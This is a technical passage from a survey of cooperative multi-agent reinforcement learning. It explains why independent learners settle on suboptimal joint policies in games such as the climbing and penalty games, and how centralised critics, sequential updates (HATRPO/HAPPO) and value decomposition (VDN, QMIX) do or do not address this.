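The climb from there to the 7, which Claus and Boutilier saw in their learners, depends on small leftover probabilities. Write q₁, q₂ and q₃ for agent 2's probabilities. Row 2 beats row 3 for agent 1 once

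q₃ + 7q₂ > 30q₁

Agent 1 therefore avoids row 2, which risks a payoff of −30, until agent 2 has almost stopped playing column 1. The update rule determines how close the pair gets to (3, 3) before agent 1 switches to row 2. Under projected gradient flow, agent 2 moves to column 3 faster than agent 1 moves to row 3, and agent 1 turns to row 2 before fully committing to row 3. With a softmax policy, the switch can be slow because the gradient on an action's logit is proportional to that action's probability, and row 2 may be rare by then.

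Agent 2 now also has to wait before switching to column 2. Column 2 yields 7 against row 2 but 0 against row 3, where column 3 would yield 5. If agent 1 no longer plays row 1, column 2 is better than column 3 only when agent 1 plays row 2 more than five-sixths of the time. Agent 2 then switches to column 2, and the team reaches the payoff of 7.

The joint policy stops improving there. When agent 1 chooses between rows 1 and 2, and agent 2 between columns 1 and 2, action 1 gives each agent the higher expected reward only if the other plays it more than 37/78 of the time (about 47 per cent), so neither agent switches to it first. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes learners that score actions by their average reward taking the same route, from the third action to the second, where they get stuck.

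Large negative rewards are not essential to any of this. Wei and Luke's own example contains none:

| | Column a | Column b | Column c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row a | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Row b | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Row c | 0 | 6 | 7 |

The averages are 3.33, 3.67 and 4.33, so both agents prefer c and the team settles for 7 instead of 10. Adding the same number to every cell of a game leaves the policy gradient unchanged, so it makes no difference whether a reward is negative. The outcome depends on how much the team loses by a failed attempt compared with playing safe.

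In the penalty game, all three actions have the same average payoff against a uniformly random partner when k = −8. Below that threshold, both agents shift toward the second action and end at the equilibrium worth 2. Above it, they shift away from the second action, but the first and third remain tied. If both agents start with exactly uniform policies and follow exact gradients, the tie persists, and each agent ends up choosing independently between the first and third actions with equal probability. Their average payoff is then (k + 10)/2, which is 5 when k = 0. The teams trained by Zhao and colleagues earned 10 per round at k = 0, so chance must have broken the tie.

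Sampling also makes the threshold less sharp. The Q-learners in Claus and Boutilier sometimes reached an optimal joint action at k = −10, where exact averages would have led them to the joint action with payoff 2. A lucky run of early samples can make a risky action look good long enough for the partner to respond to it.

Luck of that kind becomes rare when the penalty is severe. If k = −100 and agent 2 still plays column 1 in 5 per cent of rounds, row 1 beats row 2 for agent 1 only if agent 2 plays column 3 more than 57.5 per cent of the time. If agent 2 plays column 1 in 10 per cent of rounds, row 1 is worse than row 2 even if agent 2 plays column 3 in all the others.

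### Where the idea comes from

The term "relative overgeneralization" comes from evolutionary computing. Wiegand (2003), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms*, studied methods that split a problem into parts and evolve a separate population of candidates for each part. These methods can score a candidate only by combining it with candidates from the other populations, just as an agent's action earns a reward only in combination with its partners' actions. Wiegand defined relative overgeneralization as the tendency of such populations to move towards regions where many strategies do well relative to their partners. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* describes the candidates that win out as jacks-of-all-trades, which do reasonably well with the average partner but may be far from the best with the right one.

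Wiegand stressed that the problem remains with perfect information, infinite populations and no noise, so more data alone won't remove it. One of the dissertation's theorems gives an extreme example, in which a string of bits scores highest when every bit is 1, but among all other strings, those with more 1s score lower. The search cuts the string into four or more equal pieces of at least two bits each, and improves each piece separately while holding the others fixed. As the string gets longer, the probability of missing the best string approaches 1 exponentially fast. Extra running time doesn't help, because filling one piece with 1s lowers the score unless every other piece is already all 1s.

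Liviu Panait, Sean Luke and colleagues studied the problem further in evolutionary search. In 2006 they published a learning algorithm for repeated games that was meant to overcome it. Wei and Luke's algorithm is a heavily revised version of the 2006 algorithm.

Papers on multi-agent learning also use the terms "action shadowing" and "shadowed equilibria", with different meanings. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the first action of the climbing game is shadowed, because its value stays hidden until the partner plays the matching action often enough. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* applies "shadow equilibrium" to the cell worth 5, which is not a Nash equilibrium. Wei and Luke treat relative overgeneralization as a particular case of action shadowing.

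### A theorem about starting regions

Ye and colleagues prove a result about policy gradient over product policies that is more general than a few worked examples. In some tasks, a whole region of starting parameters leads to a suboptimal policy if the learning rate is small enough. The region has positive volume, so a random initialisation can land in it.

They introduce the argument with a game that has 10, 5 and 1 on the diagonal and −30 everywhere else. Suppose both agents always choose the second action, worth 5, and suppose that the gradient there were not zero. A small enough step along it would then raise the expected reward. The only better cell is the 10, which requires both agents to move. If agent 1 shifts probability ε₁ to the first action and agent 2 shifts ε₂, they reach the 10 with probability ε₁ε₂ and hit a −30 with probability ε₁ + ε₂ − 2ε₁ε₂. The expected reward changes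 by

−35(ε₁ + ε₂) + 75ε₁ε₂

This is negative for small shifts, because the product of two small numbers is much smaller than their sum. No small step can raise the reward, so the gradient must be zero. The same reasoning applies to the cell worth 1.

A zero gradient at one point doesn't show that training from nearby ends there. The full proof uses a different game with m actions per agent, rewards 1, 2, …, m along the diagonal, and 0 elsewhere. Moving away from a diagonal cell loses reward in proportion to the size of the move, while any gain from reaching another diagonal cell is at most proportional to the square of that size. Every diagonal cell is therefore a local optimum, and m − 1 of them are suboptimal. Ye and colleagues then consider the policies near a suboptimal cell that have almost as high a reward as the cell itself. A small enough gradient step never lowers the reward and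 is too short to reach a distant region with an equally high reward, so a policy in this neighbourhood stays there for the rest of training.

The proof assumes that the policy is a smooth function of its parameters with bounded first and second derivatives, and that the parameters can represent every product policy. A softmax policy with finite logits fails the last condition because it never gives an action a probability of exactly 1, but agents using one can still move towards a poor joint policy. In the game with actions a and b, the softmax only multiplies each slope by a positive factor, so two agents that both start below 1/3 still move towards b.

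A more important limit is that the theorem doesn't say how likely a bad start is. In the 10/5/1 game, the three actions average −16.67, −18.33 and −19.67 against a random partner. A team that starts at random therefore heads for the 10, since the cost of a mismatch is the same for every action and cancels out. It takes a game like the climbing game, where some actions are much safer than others, to put the usual starting point inside a bad region. (Ye and colleagues prove a companion theorem for value decomposition, which fails for reasons of its own.)

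### What the convergence theorems promise

Several theorems show that separate policy gradients converge to an equilibrium in Markov potential games. In such a game, whenever one agent alone changes its policy, a single function shared by all agents, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as that agent's own return. Every cooperative game is a Markov potential game, with the team's return as the potential.

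Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, prove that independent policy gradient converges to Nash policies in a number of steps that grows polynomially as the required error shrinks. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, improve the rate for finding an ε-Nash equilibrium, which is a joint policy from which no agent can gain more than ε by changing its own policy alone. With exact gradients, their method needs on the order of 1/ε² iterations, and this bound doesn't depend explicitly on the number of states. When gradients are estimated from samples and policies use function approximation, it needs on the order of 1/ε⁵ samples.

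The natural policy gradient does better still. It rescales each step to account for how much the step changes the policy, rather than just its parameters. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves that, with a small enough fixed step size, the final policies converge to an equilibrium, which is a stronger result than one about an average of the policies along the way. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lowers the number of iterations to the order of 1/ε, the same order known for a single agent, under mild assumptions and with exact evaluation of the policies.

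These results rule out endless cycling, which can happen in games where interests conflict. They also weaken a common explanation for why cooperative teams fail, that each agent's partners keep changing while it learns. *Towards Principled Multi-Agent Task Agnostic Exploration* (Zamboni, Mutti and Restelli, 2025) uses the fact that independent policy gradients on a common objective are equivalent to policy gradient on the joint policy. Changes in partners' behavior do make learning from samples harder, but if the gradients are exact, the agents' simultaneous steps add up to a single uphill step on the team's return. In the climbing game, these joint steps consistently go uphill, but they lead to the payoff of 7.

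None of the theorems guarantees more than that, because (2, 2) is a Nash equilibrium and satisfies all of them with ε = 0. A faster method gets the team there sooner, but its bad basin isn't necessarily smaller. In the game with actions a and b, the natural policy gradient has the same saddle as projected gradient flow, but the boundary between the basins curves outward, running from one mismatch corner to the other. The worse equilibrium therefore attracts about 26 per cent of the square, compared with 22 per cent under projected gradient flow.

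An equilibrium can fall far short of the best joint policy. In the diagonal game from Ye and colleagues' proof, one equilibrium is worth 1 and the best is worth m, however large m is. Garrido-Merchán uses the term "equilibrium-selection gap" for this kind of difference between what a central planner achieves and what separate agents may settle for.

A large gap between the rewards for matching on a and on b isn't necessarily dangerous by itself. If the 2 in the two-action game becomes 100, the worse basin shrinks to about 0.02 per cent of the square, because even a slight chance of matching on a now makes action a worthwhile. But if a mismatch also carries a penalty of 10,000, just under half of all starting points lead to the equilibrium worth 1. When training a team, it is therefore more useful to compare the penalty for a failed attempt with the extra reward from success than to look at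 the size of the reward alone.

### When a zero gradient isn't even an equilibrium

The guarantee gets even weaker when agents can't see the full state. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* shows this with a system that has three states, L, M and R. Agent 1 chooses between actions ℓ and r without seeing the state, and agent 2 has nothing to decide. The team earns 1 for each step in L or R and 0 for each step in M. Action ℓ moves the system from R to M or from M to L, and keeps it in L if it is already there. Action r moves the system from L to M or from M to R, and keeps it in R if it is already there.

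If agent 1 plays ℓ with probability p, the long-run average reward is

J(p) = 1 − 1 / (1 + p/(1 − p) + (1 − p)/p)

At p = 1/2 this equals 2/3, and by symmetry its slope is zero. Yet agent 1 could earn 10/13, or about 0.77, by playing ℓ a quarter of the time. It could do better still by always playing r, which takes the system to R and keeps it there for a reward of 1 in every step. The gradient vanishes at the worst policy available, which is also where an agent that chooses at random begins.

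The cause is again averaging, this time over states instead of partners' actions. At p = 1/2, the advantage of ℓ is +1/3 in L, 0 in M and −1/3 in R, and the system spends equal time in each. Agent 1 can't tell the states apart, so its gradient contains only the average, which is zero. A perfect critic with access to the full state wouldn't change this, because the advantages cancel after the critic has computed them.

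In practice, however, this example is a much milder trap than the game with actions a and b. Agent 1 is at a minimum, so any sampling error moves it off that point, and gradient steps then move it further away. In the game with actions a and b, gradient steps reverse a small move away from (b, b).

The example does show why a small gradient is weak evidence that a team has reached an equilibrium. The same paper proves that its decentralised actor-critic reaches policies with a small gradient, up to errors from sampling, critic approximation and ignoring distant agents. Its proof of global convergence requires a strong entropy bonus, which changes the objective. The paper also defines a more informative measure, the Nash gap, as the most an agent could gain by changing only its own policy. Testing policy changes one agent at a time gives a lower-bound estimate of this gap, and would immediately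 find the improvement in the three-state system.

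## What a centralised critic and turn-by-turn updates change

Giving the critic more information and updating the agents one after another are natural first fixes for a stuck team. Both can make training steadier, but neither raises a team's payoff in the climbing game from 7 to 11.

### An exact critic leaves the average gradient unchanged

Suppose the critic in the climbing game has the exact value of all nine cells, including the 11 at (1, 1). Agent 1 draws row 1, agent 2 draws a column, and agent 1's update uses the critic's value for that cell. If agent 2 still picks columns uniformly, row 1 gives 11, −30 and 0 equally often, and the three rows average −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67 as before. Row 3 still gains probability, even with an exact critic, because agent 1 controls only the row.

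Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) prove the general result in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A centralised critic takes in every agent's history and action, while decentralised critics each take in only one agent's. Once both kinds have converged, the decentralised value is the centralised value averaged over the partners' histories and actions, so each actor's expected gradient is the same either way. In the climbing game, with 50 runs per method, both kinds ended at (3, 3), worth 5, while a single controller choosing joint actions always found the joint action worth 11. The runs that ended at (3, 3) had probably not finished learning, because (3, 3) is not an equilibrium.

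*Learning Explicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows the same thing in a trained network. In its game, two agents choose between A, B and C. The team earns 15 if both choose A, −12 if only one does, and 10 if neither does. After 10,000 steps, COMA's critic estimated the value of (A, A) at 14.9, but both agents had stopped choosing A and the team was earning 10.

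Such a critic is still useful for diagnosis. Comparing its value for the team's current joint action with its values for the alternatives takes little computation and gives candidates for the deviation test. These candidates need checking in the environment, because the critic's values for joint actions the team no longer tries may be out of date.

### COMA, MAPPO and MADDPG

COMA, which Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, gives each agent its own advantage:

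Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ) Q(s, (a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ))

Here a₋ᵢ stands for the partners' actions. The sum over agent i's own actions a′ᵢ is called a counterfactual baseline because it estimates what the team would have earned on average had only agent i acted differently. With both agents uniform in the climbing game, agent 1's advantages are:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
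| Row 1 | 17.33 | −22.33 | −3.67 | −2.89 |
| Row 2 | −23.67 | 14.67 | 2.33 | −2.22 |
| Row 3 | 6.33 | 7.67 | 1.33 | 5.11 |

The averages equal the ordinary advantages. The baseline b doesn't depend on agent i's own action, and that agent's probabilities always sum to 1, so the baseline adds Σ ∇πᵢ b = b ∇1 = 0 to the expected gradient. Amato notes that the same is true of any baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own action. Foerster and colleagues therefore prove convergence only to a local optimum, and (2, 2) is one.

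MAPPO gives every agent the same advantage. For the joint action (1, 3), which has a reward of 0 when the team's average is −3.44, both agents get an advantage of 3.44. COMA gives agent 1 an advantage of −3.67, because row 1 is the worst reply to column 3, and gives agent 2 an advantage of 6.33. COMA's credit is more accurate on each sample, but over many samples the two methods update each agent's policy in the same direction, leaving aside PPO's clipping. MAPPO and IPPO are identical in a matrix game, because there is only one state and both critics estimate the same number. Papoudakis and colleagues found identical scores for them, as we would expect.

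Recent work on per-agent advantages improves the credit without changing the destination. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization*, extend COMA's idea over several time steps. Their estimator, GPAE, adds up temporal-difference errors of the form

δᵢ = r + γVᵢ(s′, a′₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s, a₋ᵢ)

where Vᵢ averages over agent i's own action but keeps the partners' actions as they were. A parameter λ sets how much weight later errors get. At λ = 1 the expected sum is COMA's advantage, so the policy gradient stays the same.

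Kim and colleagues tested credit assignment in a battle with three allied units, where one unit had a 5 per cent chance of stopping. A shared advantage can't show which unit had stopped. GPAE produced the largest gap between that unit's advantage and its teammates'. COMA also produced a gap, but its win rate was much lower than the other methods'. Kim and colleagues attribute this to errors in COMA's one-step estimates. They count the unchanged gradient as a strength because it means the estimator adds no bias. For a team in the wrong basin of attraction, it also means better credit leads to the same joint policy. In a one-step game, GPAE gives exactly the advantages in the table above.

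MADDPG takes the partners' actions from stored experience, so it averages over their past actions rather than their current policies, and Lyu and colleagues' theorem doesn't strictly apply. But each step still follows the critic's slope at one agent's current action, with the other agents' actions held fixed.

Chen and colleagues tested this on a game where two agents each pick a number between −10 and 10. The reward has a broad hill that peaks at 0 when both pick −5, and a narrow hill that peaks at 5 when both pick 5. MADDPG learned an accurate estimate of the reward but still ended on the broad hill. Only about 9 per cent of the possible pairs lie on the narrow hill. If only one agent switched from −5 to 5, the reward would fall from 0 to −3.2.

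### Where the noise goes

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017), which introduced MADDPG, argued that a centralised critic makes gradients less noisy. Much of the variation in an agent's return comes from its partners' actions, and the critic can account for those actions if it receives them as input. Lyu and colleagues agree that this makes the critic's learning more stable, but they prove that, once the critics have converged, the actor's gradient has at least as much variance with a centralised critic as with a decentralised one.

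A centralised critic can give the policy gradient much higher variance than a decentralised one. When both agents choose actions uniformly at random in the climbing game, the variance of a one-sample gradient, summed over agent 1's three logits, is 4.4 with a converged decentralised critic that scores agent 1's actions. It is 138 with a centralised critic and an ordinary baseline, and 121 with a centralised critic and COMA's baseline. The decentralised critic's value estimates already average over the partner's actions, whereas with a centralised critic this averaging happens in the actor's updates, one sample at a time.

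The drawback of a decentralised critic is that the average it has learned goes out of date whenever a partner's policy changes. Lyu and colleagues therefore describe the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance, and across a wide range of tasks the two kinds of critic mostly performed alike. Where they differed, the decentralised critic often did better. In Dec-Tiger, two agents can listen for a tiger before opening one of two doors, and they do best if both open the safe door together. Agents with a centralised critic stopped listening and opened an agreed door on the first step. In Capture Target, where agents must catch a moving target simultaneously, the centralised critic fell behind as the grid grew from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12.

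The Move Box result bears most directly on poor joint policies. Two agents can push a heavy box to a near goal worth 10 or a far goal worth 100, and with either kind of critic they settled on the near goal.

Foerster and colleagues got a much more favourable result for centralised critics in StarCraft battles, where each unit had a short field of view. These are mean win rates, in per cent, over 35 runs:

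| Allied units | Independent critics | Centralised critic | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 47 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 67 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 18 | 65 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27 | 36 | 47 |

The first two columns both use critics that estimate a state value. The theorem assumes converged critics, so the results don't contradict it. They may also reflect a difference in information. Foerster and colleagues gave the centralised critic the global state, which the units couldn't observe, while Lyu and colleagues restricted both kinds of critic to observation histories so that only centralisation varied. A centralised critic is worth trying when hidden information makes values hard to learn, but it is unlikely to help when the deviation test shows that only a joint change would.

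### Centralised-decentralised mismatch

Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *DOP*, gave the name "centralised-decentralised mismatch" to the trouble that partners' actions cause when they enter an actor's update through a joint critic. For agent i with history τᵢ and action aᵢ, the variance of the gradient is

Var[Q(τ, (aᵢ, a₋ᵢ))] × (∇log πᵢ)(∇log πᵢ)ᵀ

where τ stands for all agents' histories and the variance is over the partners' actions. The second factor depends only on agent i. The first grows when partners explore or play badly. In the climbing game it is 300 for row 1 and 5.6 for row 3, so the estimate is noisiest for the very action the team needs.

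Wang and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. When one agent plays badly, it lowers the joint value of its partners' actions, including the right ones. The partners then play the right actions less often, which lowers the value of the first agent's good actions.

This account conflates noise with relative overgeneralization. More samples or a better estimator can reduce noise, but relative overgeneralization remains even without noise and needs a different remedy.

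In the main example in *DOP*, which is about noise, three agents have 14 actions each, and the team earns 10 for one particular combination and −10 for every other. Against random partners, an agent's right action averages −9.90 and its other actions average −10, so the exact gradient favours the right action. But the standard deviation of the right action's value is about fourteen times its lead over the others, and random play finds the winning combination fewer than four times on average in the 10,000 training steps. COMA and MADDPG did worse here than DOP, whose decomposed critic keeps partners' actions out of each actor's update. Wang and colleagues prove that this critic still ranks an agent's actions by their average value over the partners' current policies, so overgeneralization remains even after the noise is removed.

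The loop does seem to occur in their Aggregation task. Five agents earn 10 if they all reach a landmark, and −10 if the episode ends first. Methods with an undecomposed critic found successful arrangements and then quickly lost them. An agent already at the landmark can't do better by leaving, whatever its partners do, so errors in the value estimates are a more likely cause of that loss than the averaging itself.

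### Changing the values the actor averages

If the average over partners is the obstacle, one option is to change what goes into it. Chen and colleagues do this with MAPPG, short for multi-agent polarization policy gradient. They replace each joint value with a weight proportional to

exp( α (Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_cur)) )

where a_cur is made up of each agent's currently most likely action and α > 0 sets how strongly the weights favour high values. A terrible outcome now counts as roughly zero instead of as a large loss.

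In the climbing game with α = 1, the −30 almost disappears from the average. If agent 2 plays only columns 1 and 2, agent 1 prefers row 1 to row 2 once agent 2 plays column 1 more than 1.8 per cent of the time. With ordinary values the threshold is 47 per cent. Chen and colleagues prove that each agent's part of the best joint action gets the highest average whenever

α > −log π₋ᵢ(a*₋ᵢ | s) / (Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a_sec))

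Here a* is the best joint action, a_sec is the second best, and π₋ᵢ(a*₋ᵢ | s) is the probability that the partners play their parts of a*. For uniform agents in the climbing game, the bound is (log 3) / 4, or about 0.27. The bound rises as the partners become less likely to play their parts of a*, and adding partners raises it further because their probabilities multiply.

In the game with payoffs of 15, −12 and 10, MAPPG was the only one of five methods to find (A, A). However, each agent gave A a probability of 0.4, and B and C 0.3 each. Agents that always take their most likely action get 15, but agents that sample from these probabilities average 0.24, far less than the 10 that COMA's agents get. MAPPG agents should therefore act greedily after training.

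The guarantee also assumes a single best joint action, which the penalty game doesn't have, and the convergence proof holds the joint values and the partners' policies fixed while an agent improves. The exponential also magnifies errors. At α = 1, overestimating a joint action by 1 multiplies its weight by 2.7. Chen and colleagues guard against this by training two critics, taking the lower estimate for each candidate action, and capping the weight. In their experiments, the method did worse without this safeguard.

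### Updating the agents in turn

The other repair is to update the agents in turn. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021) show in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that two agents can make the team worse by improving their policies at once. In their example, the reward is a₁a₂ and the actions are drawn from normal distributions with means −0.25 and 0.25 and unit variance, so the expected reward is −0.0625. If the other's policy stays fixed, agent 1 gains by raising its mean and agent 2 by lowering its own. If both move by 1, the most the example's update limit allows, the means become 0.75 and −0.75 and the expected reward falls to −0.5625. A small enough joint step would have raised it. If agent 1 moves first and agent 2 then responds to the new mean, the means become 0.75 and 1.25 and the expected reward rises to 0.9375.

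HATRPO and HAPPO turn this into a general method. It rests on an identity: for any order of the agents, the advantage of a joint action is the sum of one term per agent,

A(s, a) = A₁(s, a₁) + A₂(s, a₁, a₂) + … + Aₙ(s, a₁, …, aₙ)

Each term measures how much an agent's action adds to the expected return, given the actions of the agents before it and averaging over those of the agents after it. If every agent in turn picks an action with a positive term, the joint action must have a positive advantage. But a joint action can also have a positive advantage when some of its terms are negative. In the climbing game, when both agents choose uniformly at random, (1, 1) has an advantage of 14.44, made up of −2.89 for agent 1 and 17.33 for agent 2. Agent 1 would have to pick an action that lowers the expected return before agent 2 could pick the one that raises it.

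The exact algorithm updates the agents one at a time, in a new random order each round. The first agent maximises its expected term minus a penalty on how far its policy moves. Each later agent does the same, but computes its term with the new policies of the agents before it. An agent can always score zero by keeping its current policy, so the team's return never falls.

In practice, HATRPO's step limit and HAPPO's clipping replace the penalty. Both methods estimate the joint advantage once from the old data. For each later agent, they multiply that estimate by the ratio of new to old probabilities of the earlier agents' actions. For example, if agent 1 has just gone from equal probabilities to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, agent 2's average for column 1 changes from −6.33 to −5.7.

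The climbing game has only one step, so the exact algorithm's penalty is zero because no later states can change, and each agent jumps to its best reply. If both policies start uniform and agent 1 always updates first, agent 1 moves to row 3, agent 2 to column 3, agent 1 to row 2 and agent 2 to column 2. The expected reward rises at every step, from −3.44 to 1.67, 5, 6 and 7, but the agents end at the wrong equilibrium. If agent 2 always updates first, the expected reward goes from −3.44 to 3.67, 6 and 7.

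Another round of updates at (2, 2) changes nothing. Against column 2, agent 1's advantage terms are −37 for row 1, 0 for row 2 and −7 for row 3, so it stays at row 2. Agent 2's terms against row 2 are then −37, 0 and −1, so it stays at column 2. Reversing the update order or loosening the limit on the policy change makes no difference. The advantage of (1, 1) over the current policy is 4, which is the sum of −37 for the agent that moves first and 41 for the other. Agent 2 would gain the 41 only if agent 1 had already moved to row 1.

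Kuba and colleagues prove that every limit point of the exact algorithm is a Nash equilibrium, provided that every order of agent updates has some chance of being drawn. The algorithm stops as soon as no agent can improve the return by changing only its own policy, so it can stop at (2, 2).

Taking turns can still change which equilibrium a team reaches. In the two-action game that pays 2 for matching on *a* and 1 for matching on *b*, an agent moves to *a* if its partner plays *a* more than a third of the time, and to *b* if its partner plays it less often. If one agent starts above a third and the other below, the first to update responds to its partner's starting policy and the partner then matches it, so the random update order decides the outcome. Over all starting points, the team ends at the worse equilibrium a third of the time, compared with 22 per cent under simultaneous small steps.

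*ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na and colleagues, 2026) includes a three-action game with payoffs of 5, 10 and 20 on the diagonal and −20 elsewhere. When both agents start with a probability of 0.6 on the first action, simultaneous and turn-by-turn updates both end at the payoff of 5. Uniform starting policies lead to the 20, because the three actions average −11.67, −10 and −6.67 against a uniform partner. Matsunaga and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they write that these methods reach the 20 only from a start that strongly favours it.

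Updating agents in turn protects against updates that clash. On simulated robots whose limbs are separate agents, Kuba and colleagues found that HATRPO and HAPPO beat IPPO, MAPPO and MADDPG, and that their lead widened as the number of agents grew. Parameter sharing may explain some of that lead, since IPPO and MAPPO used one set of policy parameters for all agents and HATRPO and HAPPO didn't. Sharing can itself rule out good joint policies. If a team of n agents gets a reward of 1 only when a designated half plays 0 and the rest play 1, or the reverse, identical policies succeed with probability at most 2/2ⁿ, which is one in eight for four agents. Giving the shared network each agent's number as an input removes that restriction.

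Turn-by-turn updates slow training because the agents can't be updated in parallel. Matsunaga and colleagues left HATRPO out of their SMACv2 comparison after estimating that training would take up to 40 days. They also point out that the variance of the product of probability ratios grows exponentially with the number of agents.

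## What team reward a decomposed value function can express

Value decomposition can fail because the formula that combines the agents' values may be unable to reproduce the team's true rewards, however much data the team collects. Policy gradient methods don't have this limitation. Whether the limitation leads to a poor joint policy depends on the game and on which joint actions the team tried while learning.

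### From a sum to monotonic mixing

Let Q_tot(s, a) be the learned team value of a joint action, and Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) the value function of agent i. In these terms IGM, the condition that lets agents choose separately, requires

arg max Q_tot(s, a) = ( arg max Q₁(s, a₁), …, arg max Qₙ(s, aₙ) )

where arg max stands for the action with the highest value. The condition says nothing about whether Q_tot is accurate.

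VDN, which Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, satisfies IGM by adding the agents' values:

Q_tot(s, a) = Q₁(s, a₁) + … + Qₙ(s, aₙ)

Each term depends on only one agent's action, so maximising every term maximises the sum. Training compares Q_tot, not the individual terms, with a target, which is the team reward plus the discounted value of the best joint action in the next state. The error passes back through the sum into every agent's network, so no agent needs its own reward. The sum is exact if the team reward is itself a sum, as when two robots each earn points for their own parcels, but it can't be exact if the difference in value between two of an agent's actions depends on what a partner does.

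QMIX allows some dependence of that kind. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan et al., 2020) replaces the sum with a function that only has to satisfy ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent. This condition is enough for IGM. If the agents start from any joint action and switch one at a time to the actions that maximise their own Qᵢ, Q_tot never falls, so no joint action has a higher team value than the one they end at.

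A small mixing network computes the function:

Q_tot = W₂ ELU(W₁q + b₁) + b₂

Here q is the list of the agents' values, and ELU is an activation function that always increases with its input. Separate networks, called hypernetworks, take in the state and output the weights W₁ and W₂. QMIX uses the absolute values of these outputs, so no weight is negative and a rise in one agent's value can't lower Q_tot. The biases b₁ and b₂ can have either sign. *QMIX* (2018) uses the state to set the weights because, if the state were fed into the mixing network alongside q, the non-negative weights would also force Q_tot to rise with every state input. The mixing network is used only in training, so the agents don't need the full state when they act.

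A two-step game from Rashid and colleagues shows what QMIX can represent that a sum cannot. Agent 1's first move leads either to a state where every joint action earns the team 7, or to one where the team earns 8 if both agents choose the second action, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. With uniform data, the best-fitting sum estimates the reward of 8 as only 6.5, so VDN chooses the state with the guaranteed 7. QMIX can represent all four rewards exactly, and its team earns the 8. It can do this because the second action is always better for each agent, even though the partner's choice changes how much better it is.

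### A game that pays the agents for differing

In the XOR game, two agents choose between actions 1 and 2, and the team earns 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Each agent's better action depends on which action its partner chooses, so monotonic mixing can't represent the rewards.

Suppose two agents each choose between two actions, and the team earns 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. A function that never falls as either agent's value rises cannot represent this reward. When agent 2 plays action 2, the team earns more if agent 1 plays action 1, so the function can match the reward only if Q₁(1) > Q₁(2). When agent 2 plays action 1, the same reasoning requires Q₁(2) > Q₁(1). Q₁ does not depend on agent 2's action, so both conditions cannot hold. VDN cannot represent the reward either, because it adds the agents' values and a sum is monotonic.

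*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to every method that satisfies IGM, including QPLEX, which is more expressive than QMIX. If agent 1's two values differ, only one of the two optimal joint actions can have the highest team value. If both agents' values are tied, all four joint actions must have the same team value. This broader result relies on an exact tie between the two optima. If one had a reward of 1.1 instead of 1, some value function could satisfy IGM and match every reward. Monotonic mixing still couldn't match them, because its proof uses only the order of the rewards.

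Policy gradient doesn't have this difficulty. If p and q are the agents' probabilities of playing action 1, the expected reward is p + q − 2pq, with slope 1 − 2q in p and 1 − 2p in q. Under projected gradient flow, d(p − q)/dt = 2(p − q) while both probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1, so any difference between the agents grows until one always plays action 1 and the other always plays action 2. Exact gradients get stuck only when p and q start out equal, and sampling noise soon makes them unequal. A single policy shared by both agents can't reach an optimum, but Fu and colleagues prove that individual policies trained by stochastic policy gradient can.

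The same contrast appears in the permutation game, where n agents have n actions each and earn 1 only if all their actions differ. With four agents, 24 of the 256 joint actions pay. The best-fitting sum under uniform data has the same value, 24/256, for every joint action, so it gives the agents no reason to prefer one action to another. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, individual policies always settled on one of the 24 winning combinations. (Policies that let each agent see earlier agents' choices learned to play all 24.)

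However, a team can play a game well without representing all of its rewards. When Fu and colleagues fitted VDN, QMIX and QPLEX to uniform data from the XOR game, none of them reached zero error. They then trained the same methods on data the agents collected themselves with ε-greedy exploration, in which an agent usually takes its best action and otherwise picks at random. All three learned a value close to 1 for one of the two optimal joint actions. Once agent 1 mostly plays action 1, agent 2's average reward is higher for action 2, so the pair settles on that joint action. The learned values of some other joint actions are still badly wrong, but greedy agents never compare them.

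The failure occurs in practice in Bridge, a small grid world from the same paper. Two agents start at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge and must swap places, so one has to step aside. At each step, each agent receives a penalty proportional to its distance from its goal. The best possible score is −0.48, and policy gradient reached it in every run, with separate policies and with a shared network that received each agent's number. QMIX averaged −1.18 and QPLEX −1.48, with large differences between runs. Limited expressiveness may not be the only cause, because value decomposition methods usually share one value network among the agents, and the agents' observations in Bridge are mirror images of each other. Unless the network also receives each agent's number, two greedy agents in mirrored positions will make the same choice, whatever the mixing function can represent.

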